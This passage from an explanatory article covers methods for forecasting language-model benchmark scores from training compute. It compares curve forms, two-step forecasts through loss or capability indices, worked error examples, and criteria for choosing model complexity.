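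No form always gives the highest forecast. If the two scores had been 60% and 80%, the straight line would give 100% at the next step, the power law 90%, and the other two forms with a 100% ceiling 91%. A sigmoid's forecast is higher than the straight line's below the midpoint, where the curve is getting steeper, and lower above it.

More data helps narrow the choice among the five curves mainly if it covers a bend. Ten more models between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would reduce the noise, but the curves are nearly the same in that range.

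### Forecasting a plateau in reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested two forms with a long training run. The run used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). The pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, levelled off near 0.65.

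They then checked what forecasters would have predicted from the first half of the run. A power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU hours put the plateau at 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the plateau to 0.74. A sigmoid gave 0.645 with either starting point. The power law gave the right plateau only when they fitted it to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, when the curve was already flattening.

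Their sigmoid is the same curve as the one above, in terms of compute instead of its logarithm:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

R_C is the pass rate after compute C, R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the plateau. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. When C is much larger than C_mid, u = (C_mid/C)^B is small, so the fraction 1/(1 + u) is close to 1 − u. The formula then reduces to a power law, A − D/C^B, so the two forms should agree late in training.

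The sigmoid and its power-law approximation disagree badly before the midpoint. In the fit to the group's run with a larger batch of problems per step, C_mid is 10,909 GPU hours and B is 1.70. At 30,000 hours the sigmoid gives 85% of the total gain and the approximation gives 82%. At 5,000 hours the sigmoid gives 21% and the approximation gives minus 277%. A power law fitted to data from both sides of the midpoint can't match the sigmoid's bend. The best fit probably has a smaller exponent, so it approaches a higher plateau more slowly.

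The fitting procedure helped the sigmoid succeed, but it doesn't fully explain the success. Khatri and colleagues searched only for plateaus between 0.45 and 0.80, so their sigmoid could not have given a plateau of 1.0. However, the fitted plateau was well inside those limits, and it barely changed, to 0.655, when they fitted the entire run from the beginning. In three repeat runs at a smaller scale, the fitted plateau varied by at most 0.015.

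This is still a test on successive measurements of one model, with a fixed recipe and problems like those in its training set. Trends across different developers' models are less orderly. Even within the study, some rival recipes became unstable and got worse with more compute, which a rising sigmoid fitted to the early part of the run can't predict.

### Broken power laws and sums of two logistics

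The broken power law of Caballero and colleagues joins several power laws smoothly, with a "break" wherever one gives way to the next. With a single break it is

$$Q = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

The constant a is the score's limit at high compute, provided the last segment converges to it. For a rising score, b is negative and measures the initial shortfall from a. The break is at C = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. The curve is a + bC^(−c_0) well below d, and the exponent changes from c_0 to c_0 + c_1 well above it.

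If scores start on a flat chance floor, c_0 is zero and the floor is a + b. Setting c_1 f = 1 as well gives exactly the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues, with d as the midpoint and 1/f as B. Without that condition, the curve can leave the floor faster than it approaches the ceiling, or more slowly. The curve can also change direction if c_0 and c_0 + c_1 have opposite signs, which none of the earlier forms can do. Caballero and colleagues use this for double descent, where performance improves with scale, gets worse, and then improves again.

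The formula needs six constants for one break and three more for each further break. With enough breaks it can follow any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Extrapolation is a harder test. The formula had the smallest extrapolation error on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks, with training-set size on the horizontal axis, while the next best of four rival forms had the smallest error on 10. It also had the smallest error on 15 of 20 language tasks, including 7 of the 10 that used questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Of the other 10, five measured a language model's loss and five a translation model's loss.

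A broken power law fitted only to data from before a break can't predict that break. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the later part of the curve accurately only when the fitted data included runs with at least 720 examples, even though their data were unusually clean, with each point averaging more than 1,000 training runs.

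For scores that rise in two stages, a forecaster can add a second sigmoid:

$$Q = a + \frac{h_1}{1 + e^{-\kappa_1(x - x_1)}} + \frac{h_2}{1 + e^{-\kappa_2(x - x_2)}}$$

Each stage has its own height h_j, steepness κ_j and midpoint x_j. The score starts at a and ends at a + h_1 + h_2. If the midpoints are far apart, it levels off near a + h_1 in between. The curve has seven constants. A forecaster who has seen only the first stage can't estimate the second.

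Hog and colleagues found that, among models trained on the widest fixed range of artificial tables, the best ROC AUC stayed flat at first, rose sharply and then improved slowly. They fitted three forms to 19 points on that curve. The middle form in the table is a power law in the error with an extra penalty that fades along a logistic curve.

| Form | Typical error on the fitted points | Average back-test error | Largest excess over the curve for all models |
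|---|---|---|---|
| One logistic | 0.0140 | 0.024 | +0.008 |
| Power law with a logistic penalty | 0.0048 | 0.004 | +0.030 |
| Two logistics | 0.0038 | 0.008 | −0.002 |

A single logistic could not fit both the jump and the slow improvement. Two logistics gave the closest fit, but the power law with a penalty had half their error in the back-test, where Hog and colleagues fitted the curves to scores at smaller amounts of compute and predicted scores at larger ones. They still chose the two logistics because of the last column.

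That column comes from extending each curve to 10^19 FLOP and comparing it with a curve for all of their models. The best model from a restricted group can't beat the best model overall at the same compute, yet the power law with a penalty went as much as 0.030 above the overall curve. This check is sensible and uses information the back-test doesn't use, but it isn't conclusive, because the overall curve is itself a fit and 10^19 FLOP is a hundred times their largest training budget. The back-test measured errors over a much shorter extrapolation.

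### Monotone splines

A spline makes no commitment to a particular formula. The forecaster divides the compute axis at points called knots and joins short polynomial pieces there. An I-spline does this with basis functions that each rise from 0 to 1 over a few neighbouring intervals and stay flat elsewhere:

$$g(x) = w_0 + w_1 I_1(x) + \dots + w_K I_K(x), \qquad w_1, \dots, w_K \ge 0$$

Since no piece falls and only the weight w_0 can be negative, the curve can't fall. It can bend as often as the knots allow. Below the first knot it equals w_0, and above the last it stays at the sum of all the weights. A standard I-spline with its last knot at the largest model therefore forecasts no further progress. With knots beyond the largest model, the weights there depend on assumptions, not data.

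Zhang and colleagues compared a flexible spline with a sigmoid for fitting the upper edge of scores, which they defined as the score that 98% of models with a given compute stay below. They put the spline through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. The spline was very slightly more accurate on the models they fitted, and the two were equally accurate on models from the following period. The share of models under the curve missed the target by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid, 2.4 for the spline and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

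So the extra flexibility made almost no improvement there, which is some support for the sigmoid. However, Zhang and colleagues compared only compute levels that appeared in both periods, to avoid extrapolating. The result shows that a sigmoid's shape transfers to newer models of sizes already seen, but not how well it transfers to larger ones.

Evidence on how splines extrapolate comes from medicine. *Bayesian shape-constrained regression for quantifying Alzheimer's disease biomarker progression* (2025) uses simulated patients to compare a logistic curve, a monotone spline and a spline that has to be S-shaped. The spline without the S-shape constraint did very badly because it couldn't extrapolate beyond the observed range of time. The S-shaped spline performed much closer to the logistic. When the true simulated curve was an asymmetric S, the logistic's average error was still similar to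 the splines', but its estimate of the steepest point was badly biased and its stated uncertainty was too small. A forecaster who is confident that a curve is S-shaped but unsure whether it is symmetric could use the S-shaped spline, though its intervals would be somewhat unreliable.

### Tasks that follow none of these curves

All of the forms so far, apart from the broken power law, assume that scores rise with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a simple rising trend appears in 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which trained models of many sizes on several collections of text. The expected pattern was a straight line after a simple transformation of the model's loss on held-out text. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed it.

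They sorted the other 28 into five types:

- inverse scaling, where better models score worse
- non-monotonic scaling, where the trend changes direction
- noisy scaling, where there is improvement but the points scatter widely
- trendless scaling
- breakthrough scaling, where scores stay low and then climb steeply

The horizontal axis is loss, not compute. For a fixed recipe, switching to compute shouldn't help a line fit the tasks that change direction or have no trend, because loss falls steadily as compute grows, so the switch only stretches the curve horizontally. But Lourie and colleagues note that a sigmoid describes the breakthrough tasks better than a line, so these tasks are evidence against the linear form but not against all of the forms above. The 39% figure is for straight lines fitted to one group's models and tasks.

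The trend also depends on seemingly minor choices, such as which text is used to measure loss, even when the models and their benchmark scores stay the same. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 text, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another web-based collection, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code.

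Differences in the test setup mattered as well. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues on 10 tasks that both had used, and three showed different trends:

- CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was non-monotonic in Gadre's results and followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. Gadre's version had fewer answer choices.
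- BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, seemed trendless in Magnusson's results, because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Gadre's wider range made the trend visible.
- On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, both studies found improvement, but the shape and the amount of noise were very different.

The BoolQ case is the most reassuring of these, since more widely spaced models would have fixed it. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. They note that training neural networks was once very hard and became routine as methods improved, and that better ways to measure and estimate trends might bring similar progress here. For now, they recommend that people plot any trend they rely on and check it in their own setting.

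### Smooth averages of questions that jump

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and its curve against compute can have a very different shape from the curves for individual questions. A model gets each question right or wrong, so the curve for one question jumps between the two, once or back and forth several times.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how multiple-choice scoring weakens the correlation between scores and compute. On the science test ARC-Challenge, the log probability that a model gives to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability by the total for all the listed answers cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Marking only the top answer as right or wrong reduced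 the correlations further. The correlations weaken because a multiple-choice result also depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers, which move up and down as models grow.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows how such questions can add up to a smooth curve. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give each question j a difficulty z_j and a discrimination d_j, which measures how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Each model has an ability θ. The expected score on N questions is

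$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_j(\theta - z_j)}}, \qquad \theta = a\log C + b$$

Across 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions from 10 benchmarks, ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each question therefore has its own sigmoid in log compute, and the benchmark's curve is the average of these sigmoids.

If the discriminations are high, the chance of answering each question correctly rises sharply around a particular amount of compute, the question's midpoint. The score at x is then close to the share of questions with midpoints below x. For example, suppose the chance of a correct answer on any one question goes from 10% to 90% over half an order of magnitude of compute, and the midpoints follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The average score then takes about 2.6 orders of magnitude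 to go from 10% to 90%, almost entirely because the questions vary in difficulty.

The spread of question difficulty also explains the other shapes. If the questions fall into two clusters of difficulty, the score rises in two steps, like the sum of two logistics. If all the questions are about equally hard, the score jumps all at once. Four-digit addition is close to that extreme. Researchers call a sudden rise after a long flat stretch an emergent ability, and whether a benchmark shows one depends partly on which questions its designers chose.

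The averaging argument assumes that every question gets easier as models grow. Wu and Lo (*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2025) found cases where this fails. They tested 56 language models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into 10 groups by difficulty. They measured performance with a continuous score based on the probability of the correct answer, rather than with accuracy. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it improved. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, then climbed steeply.

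One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 0.29 to the option that would be correct without "doesn't" and 0.18 to the right answer. A somewhat larger model could do worse if it learns to recognise the topic before it learns to handle the negation.

Sorting the questions by difficulty may exaggerate the pattern. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by how the smaller models had performed, so the "hard" group includes some questions on which those models were unlucky, and the "easy" group includes some on which they were lucky. Larger models would tend to do better on the hard group and worse on the easy group even without any real change of direction.

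Still, a flat total can hide changes that a forecaster could use. Wu and Lo fitted separate polynomials to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the point where accuracy took off. They averaged the two extrapolations and converted the result back into accuracy. They report that this captured the later rise on MMLU, an arithmetic test and a set of questions in Persian. However, they located the take-off by eye, from plots that included the larger models. A forecaster with only the smaller models would not know how close the take-off was.

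## Predicting scores directly or through an intermediate measure

Most of the curves so far predict the score directly from compute. A two-step fit uses an intermediate quantity, such as the model's loss. One curve predicts loss from compute, and a second predicts the score from loss. To forecast a larger model's score, the forecaster uses the first curve to predict its loss, then the second to convert that loss into a score.

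Write x for log10 C, as before, and z for the intermediate measure. The simplest version is a straight line followed by a sigmoid:

$$z = c_0 + c_1 x, \qquad Q = \sigma(b_0 + b_1 z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives Q = σ(b_0 + b_1c_0 + b_1c_1x), which is an ordinary sigmoid in log compute. Using an intermediate measure therefore keeps the same functional form but changes which data determine each constant. The sigmoid can be fitted to models whose training compute is undisclosed, and the line can be fitted to models that were never evaluated on the benchmark.

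Loss levels off at a limit E, so the forecast score levels off at the value the second curve gives for a loss of E. Scaling studies often estimate E poorly, so the forecast ceiling can be inaccurate too.

### Four versions from 2024

Several groups released two-step methods within a year of one another. The main difference is the intermediate measure.

- Meta, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), used the log probability that a model gives to the correct answers on the benchmark itself.
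- Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used the loss on held-out web text to predict the average error over 17 tasks. (They first released this work in 2024, and it is the source of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues sorted.)
- The Allen Institute for AI, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), trained a "ladder" of small models and also used the log probability of the correct answer.
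- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a few capability measures that they extracted from public models' scores on standard benchmarks.

### How error passes through the second step

Suppose the first curve is off by δ at the target model's compute, and the second curve, h, is off by η at the target's true z. For small errors, the forecast score is off by about h'(z)δ + η, where h'(z) is the slope of the second curve. If the two errors are independent, the variances add:

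$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q) \approx h'(z)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

The first step's variance is multiplied by the squared slope of the second curve, and the second step's own variance is added on top.

As a made-up example, suppose the second curve is a sigmoid from 0 to 100% with b_1 = 2, so its slope at score Q is 2Q(1 − Q). The first step predicts z with a standard error of 0.15, and the second step has its own error of 3 points.

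| Forecast score | Slope, in points per unit of z | Error from first step | Error from second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 7.5 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 80% | 32 | 4.8 | 3 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 3.3 |

In the steep middle, nearly all of the error comes from the first step. Halving the second step's error there would reduce the total only from 8.1 to 7.6 points, while halving the first step's would reduce it to 4.8. On the flat top, errors in the first step hardly affect the forecast. An accurate forecast for an almost solved benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the first step works.

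The approximation breaks down when the slope changes a lot within the range of the first step's error. This is a problem near the floor, where forecasters most want a warning of a coming jump. At a score of 5%, the slope in the example is 9.5 points per unit. If a model's z is one unit higher than predicted, the formula gives a score of about 14%, but the model would actually score 28%. If z is one unit lower, the model would score just under 1%, so the possible errors are very lopsided.

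If the same training runs go into both steps, the errors aren't independent and can partly cancel. Suppose the largest run gets an unusually low loss by chance, with no effect on its score. The first curve then predicts losses that are too low, which raises the score forecast. In the second fit, that run's score is low for its loss, which pulls the curve down and lowers the forecast.

### Fitting on measured loss and forecasting from predicted loss

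The second curve usually appears to fit very well. In Krajewski and colleagues' suite, logistic curves based on loss, log probability or similar measures mostly explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. But these fits use measured losses. A forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet has to use a predicted loss, so it also includes the first step's error.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives how errors in measured losses affect a forecast when loss follows a power law, L = AC^(−b). Taking logarithms gives a straight line, so the predicted log loss is a weighted sum of the measured log losses. An error in one measured log loss changes the prediction by that error times its weight. The errors come from random seeds, noise in the estimate and a limited budget for tuning the training settings.

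For nine runs spaced like the models in the earlier straight-line example, the largest run again has a weight of 0.51 in a forecast one order of magnitude further out. If poor tuning makes that run's loss 1% too high, the forecast loss is about 0.5% too high, or 0.01 for a loss of 2. On a benchmark that gains 10 points for every 0.1 fall in loss, the forecast score would be one point too low.

Noise in the measured losses also flattens the second curve. It spreads the points sideways without changing their heights, so the least-squares slope is too shallow. For a straight line, if the noise variance is a tenth of the variance of the true losses, the slope shrinks by 9%. The flatter line is the right one for predicting the score of another model whose loss is measured with the same noise. A loss read off a smooth curve doesn't contain that noise, so a forecast that should be 30 points above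 the average of the fitted models would be only 27 points above it. Adding more models with equally noisy losses doesn't remove this bias. (If a run's loss is low because the model really is better, its score benefits too, and there is no flattening.)

The second step also has to extrapolate, because the target's loss is usually lower than any in the fit. Gadre and colleagues ran into this. Their second step was

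$$\mathrm{Err} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where Err is the average error rate over the 17 tasks, L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the chained forecast of the average error rate was within 0.05% of the true value. When Gadre and colleagues left their 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the miss grew to 10.64%. On an average error rate of 50%, that would be a miss of about 5 points. The runs behind the second fit took about 11 times as much compute as the runs behind the first, so the cheapness of forecasting loss didn't carry over to scores.

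The average also hides large misses on single tasks. For the same model, the forecast error rate was off by 5% on ARC-Easy, 14% on LAMBADA (a test of predicting a passage's last word) and 26% on HellaSwag. With C4 instead of RedPajama as the training data, the HellaSwag forecast was off by 80%, even though the forecast of the average was within 0.14%. Presumably some task forecasts were too high and others too low, so the misses cancelled in the average.

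Meta's scaling runs used at most 10^22 FLOP, and Llama 3 405B used 3,800 times as much. To avoid extrapolating in the second step, Meta included the older Llama 2 models when fitting the second curve, because they had been trained with much more compute than the scaling runs. The resulting forecast for ARC-Challenge was only slightly too low. The method assumes that the Llama 2 models, which had a different data mix and tokenizer, follow the same curve from log probability to accuracy as the Llama 3 models. The forecast was also an easy test of the method if Llama 3 405B was near the top of that curve.

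### Which loss, and for which task

A forecaster who uses loss as the intermediate measure has to choose a validation set, and the choice affects the forecast, as Lourie and colleagues showed with web text and computer code. Before the target model exists, the forecaster has little evidence for choosing one set over another.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* points out that the usual logistic second step also assumes one average loss contains all the information needed to predict scores on every task. The paper instead feeds the separate loss on each validation token, together with the model's earlier scores, into a neural network that predicts a range for a later score.

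*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) used smaller models to predict the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters. Predicting loss first and then converting it to scores gave underestimates on MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition problems. Two methods that predicted scores directly were also inaccurate, with errors of more than 3% on the same benchmarks. Grouping questions by difficulty gave better forecasts.

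There seems to be little reason to predict scores through loss in a controlled suite. The team knows the compute, loss and score of every run, so the intermediate step doesn't let them include more models, and Krajewski and colleagues found that direct fits extrapolated better.

The best argument for the extra step is that it helps on benchmarks where small models score at the floor. The log probability of the correct answer may already be improving among those models, so a forecaster can fit the first curve early. Fitting the second curve still requires some models that score above the floor, which is why Meta's older models were useful.

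### Capability measures from many benchmarks

Because published models are built in different ways, Ruan and colleagues derived the intermediate measure from the benchmark scores. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first component, PC-1, is roughly a general average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, while the first three accounted for about 97%.

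Within a family f, each component S rises in a straight line with log compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

Families differ in θ_f and ν_f, which describe how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The second step, a sigmoid from the components to the score on some other task, is the same for every family. It can therefore be fitted to data from all of the models, including ones like GPT-4 whose compute is undisclosed.

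To test the second step, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the components gave much smaller errors than compute did. But the larger models' components came from their own benchmark results, so the test shows that some scores predict others. Forecasting an untrained model's scores would also require the first step.

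### Six routes compared

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, back-tested complete routes from compute or release date to benchmark score. They predicted the score directly, through PC-1, or through a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For the indirect routes, they first fitted a straight line to the frontier models, then a sigmoid to all of the models.

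The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and predicted each group after the first using a fit to all earlier groups. They calculated PC-1 without the benchmark they were predicting. The table gives the root mean square error on frontier models, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
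|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting scores through PC-1 helped from either starting point. When starting from compute, though, the gain was only 1.4 points, and there were few frontier models to test on. Some test windows covered only two months, so the results are also weak evidence about longer forecasts.

Predicting scores from compute through Elo gave the largest error, even though Elo itself predicts scores well. When Pimpale and colleagues used the actual ratings in the second step, its error was 0.080, against 0.068 for PC-1. By the variance formula, an error of 0.080 in the second step and 0.197 overall leaves about 0.18 for the first step. This estimate is rough because the 0.080 covers all models and the 0.197 only frontier ones. The straight lines in the first step had all fitted their data well, with an R² of at least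 0.91.

### A forecast for SWE-bench Verified

They then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a model has to fix, by predicting Elo from release date and then the score from Elo. PC-1 had done slightly better in the back-test, but many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate it.

They made two forecasts because results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the issues with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The low-elicitation forecast used only the simple scaffold, on 17 models. The high-elicitation forecast added the best public results.

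| Forecast | Predicted for January 2026 | Score reached | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| High elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |

Claude Opus 4.5 reached both scores. *SWE-bench Verified*, from There's AI For That, dates the 80.9% to 24 November 2025 and lists no higher score until a model got 87.6% in April 2026. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports the 76.8%, which comes from a February 2026 leaderboard that gives every model only a command line and a simple loop.

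The high forecast missed by less than the 9.5 points typical of this route in the back-test. The low forecast did much worse. Pimpale and colleagues had called it conservative and warned that they hadn't accounted for models that reason at length before answering. The leaderboard ran Claude Opus 4.5 with a high reasoning setting, so the forecasts and the score aren't quite comparable.

The two forecasts missed in opposite directions, so at least one of the second curves must have been wrong. A model's Elo doesn't depend on the scaffold, so both forecasts should rest on the same predicted rating, and an error in that rating alone would have made both too high or both too low. The gap between scaffolds had also shrunk. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at between 77.8% and 79% with three different scaffolds.

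Under the low forecast, scores would reach 90% in January 2028. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with a small scaffold by 1 September 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is another intermediate measure, and it can combine benchmarks that few models have in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the model behind it:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(a_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

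Here C_m is the capability of model m, not its training compute. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, which equals the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope a_b is larger when the benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty.

The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They used least squares with L2 regularisation (strength 0.1), which penalises large parameter values and so steadies the estimates where data are scarce.

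The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences C_m − D_b unchanged, and doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 unknowns, with about five scores for each. For the public version of the index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Values can shift slightly with each refit, even for models with no new results.

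The fit uses neither compute nor dates, yet the capabilities of models that were the best at release rise fairly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Within three families of Llama models, capability also rises with log compute, by 0.28 to 0.46 units for each tenfold increase in compute.

The second step converts the trend into a score. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 3, the best current model scores 50%, and capability grows by 0.55 units a year. After one year the forecast is σ(3 × 0.55) = 84%, and the interval for the trend gives a range from 79% to 88%. After two years the forecast is 96%, with a range from 94% to 98%. The uncertainty about capability doubles in the second year, but the score range halves because the curve is flattening. Neither range includes errors in the benchmark's difficulty or slope. For new benchmarks, where most models score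 close to zero, the researchers think their difficulty estimates are probably too high.

The estimated rate was stable when they dropped benchmarks at random, with a median of 0.54 over 100 trials, but less stable over time. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered it to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46), and a fit with one break gave a rate of 0.35 before April 2024 and 0.69 after. The 95% interval around 0.55 doesn't account for another possible change of this kind.

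A single capability number also doesn't capture how models specialise. The index predicts scores on SWE-bench Verified that are too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better where specialisation matters.

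## How many terms the data can support

Whether a forecaster fits scores directly or through an index, they have to choose how many terms each curve has. Too many terms make predictions modestly worse within the range of the fitted models, but can make forecasts beyond that range very inaccurate.

### What an extra term costs

Suppose a team could repeat all its training runs many times and fit the same kind of curve each time. At any amount of compute x, the average squared gap between the fitted curve and the true one splits exactly into two parts:

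$$E\big[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\big] = \big(E[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)$$

E is the average over the repeats. The first part is the squared bias, where the bias is how far the average fit lies from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the fit changes from one repeat to the next. A straight line has a low variance, but it is biased wherever the true curve bends.

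At each model used in the fit, the variance of the fitted value is s² times the model's leverage. The leverages add up to K, so the average variance is Ks²/n. Each extra term therefore adds s²/n to this average, whichever term it is.

The rule fails outside the data. These are the figures for the nine made-up models from earlier, which run from x = 21 to x = 25, with the forecast one order of magnitude further out:

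| Curve | Terms | Typical error at the nine models | Standard error at x = 26 | In points, with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.47s | 0.84s | 2.5 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.58s | 1.87s | 5.6 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.67s | 4.28s | 12.8 |

Fitting a cubic instead of a line raises the error by less than 50% within the range of the data but multiplies it by five at x = 26.

To see why, let u = x − 23 and use u² − 5/3 as the quadratic's third term. Over these nine models, the term is uncorrelated with the constant and with u, so its variance adds to the line's. Its squares sum to 19.25, so its coefficient has a variance of s²/19.25. The error in the coefficient is multiplied by the term's value, which is at most 2.33 at the fitted models but 7.33 at x = 26. This adds 7.33²s²/19.25 = 2.79s² to the variance of the forecast.

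An extra term is worth this cost only if the true curve bends enough. If the truth contains a bend cu², the line misses it by 7.33c on average at x = 26. The quadratic has no such bias, but it pays the extra variance. The 7.33 appears on both sides and cancels, so the quadratic has the smaller expected error only if

$$|c| > \frac{s}{\sqrt{19.25}} = 0.23s$$

The threshold is the same at every x. With s = 3, it is 0.68 points per squared order of magnitude. A trend with that much downward bend would gain 14.7 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^21 FLOP and 9.3 at 10^25. A straight line can therefore forecast as well as a quadratic even when the trend loses more than a third of its slope over the range of the data.

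The data give only a rough estimate of c. The quadratic fitted to the nine scores has c = 0.57, with a standard error of 0.68. It forecasts 80% at x = 26, against 76% for the line. The threshold is exactly one standard error of c, so when the true c is near the threshold, a forecaster can't tell from the fit which side it is on.

A wider range of compute helps much more than extra models. The standard error of c is inversely proportional to the square of the range, but only to the square root of the number of models. If the nine models all lay between x = 23 and x = 25, the threshold would rise from 0.23s to 0.91s. Halving the threshold would take either a 41% wider range or four times as many models.

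### Information criteria

In practice forecasters often choose the number of terms with a score that rewards a close fit and charges for each constant. The two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\log \hat L, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\log n - 2\log \hat L$$

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. Both start with −2 log L̂, where L̂ is the highest probability density that the form can give the data. AIC then adds 2 for each estimated constant, and BIC adds log n, where n is the number of models. BIC's penalty is the larger one once there are eight models. The number of constants, k, includes the error variance. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, −2 log L̂ is n log(RSS/n) plus a number that is the same for every form, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals.

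AIC and BIC penalize extra constants differently because they estimate different things. AIC estimates how well the fitted curve would predict new scores at the same amounts of compute. BIC approximates how probable the data are under each form, averaged over the values its constants might have. As the sample grows, BIC tends to select the correct form, if it is among the candidates. Neither criterion measures the error at compute levels outside the data, which is the error a forecaster cares about.

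For the nine scores, the sum of squared residuals is 62 for the line, 55.7 for the quadratic and 55.6 for the cubic. Going from the line to the quadratic lowers the fit term in AIC and BIC by 0.96, but the extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 under AIC or 2.2 under BIC, so both criteria are lowest for the line.

With only nine models, AIC and BIC often select a quadratic when the truth is a straight line. If the errors are independent and normal, AIC does so in 27% of samples and BIC in 25%. Noise bends the points most in those samples, so the quadratic's forecasts there are worse than its usual standard error implies. A standard small-sample correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC and cuts the rate to about 4%, but it also makes AIC miss more real bends.

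Both criteria also assume that n counts independent observations. Suppose a forecaster enters each of the nine scores ten times. The fitted curves stay the same, but n is now 90, and the quadratic's advantage from its closer fit rises from 0.96 to 9.6. BIC's penalty for the extra term rises only from 2.2 to 4.5. BIC therefore now favors the quadratic, although the table contains no new information.

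### Cross-validation

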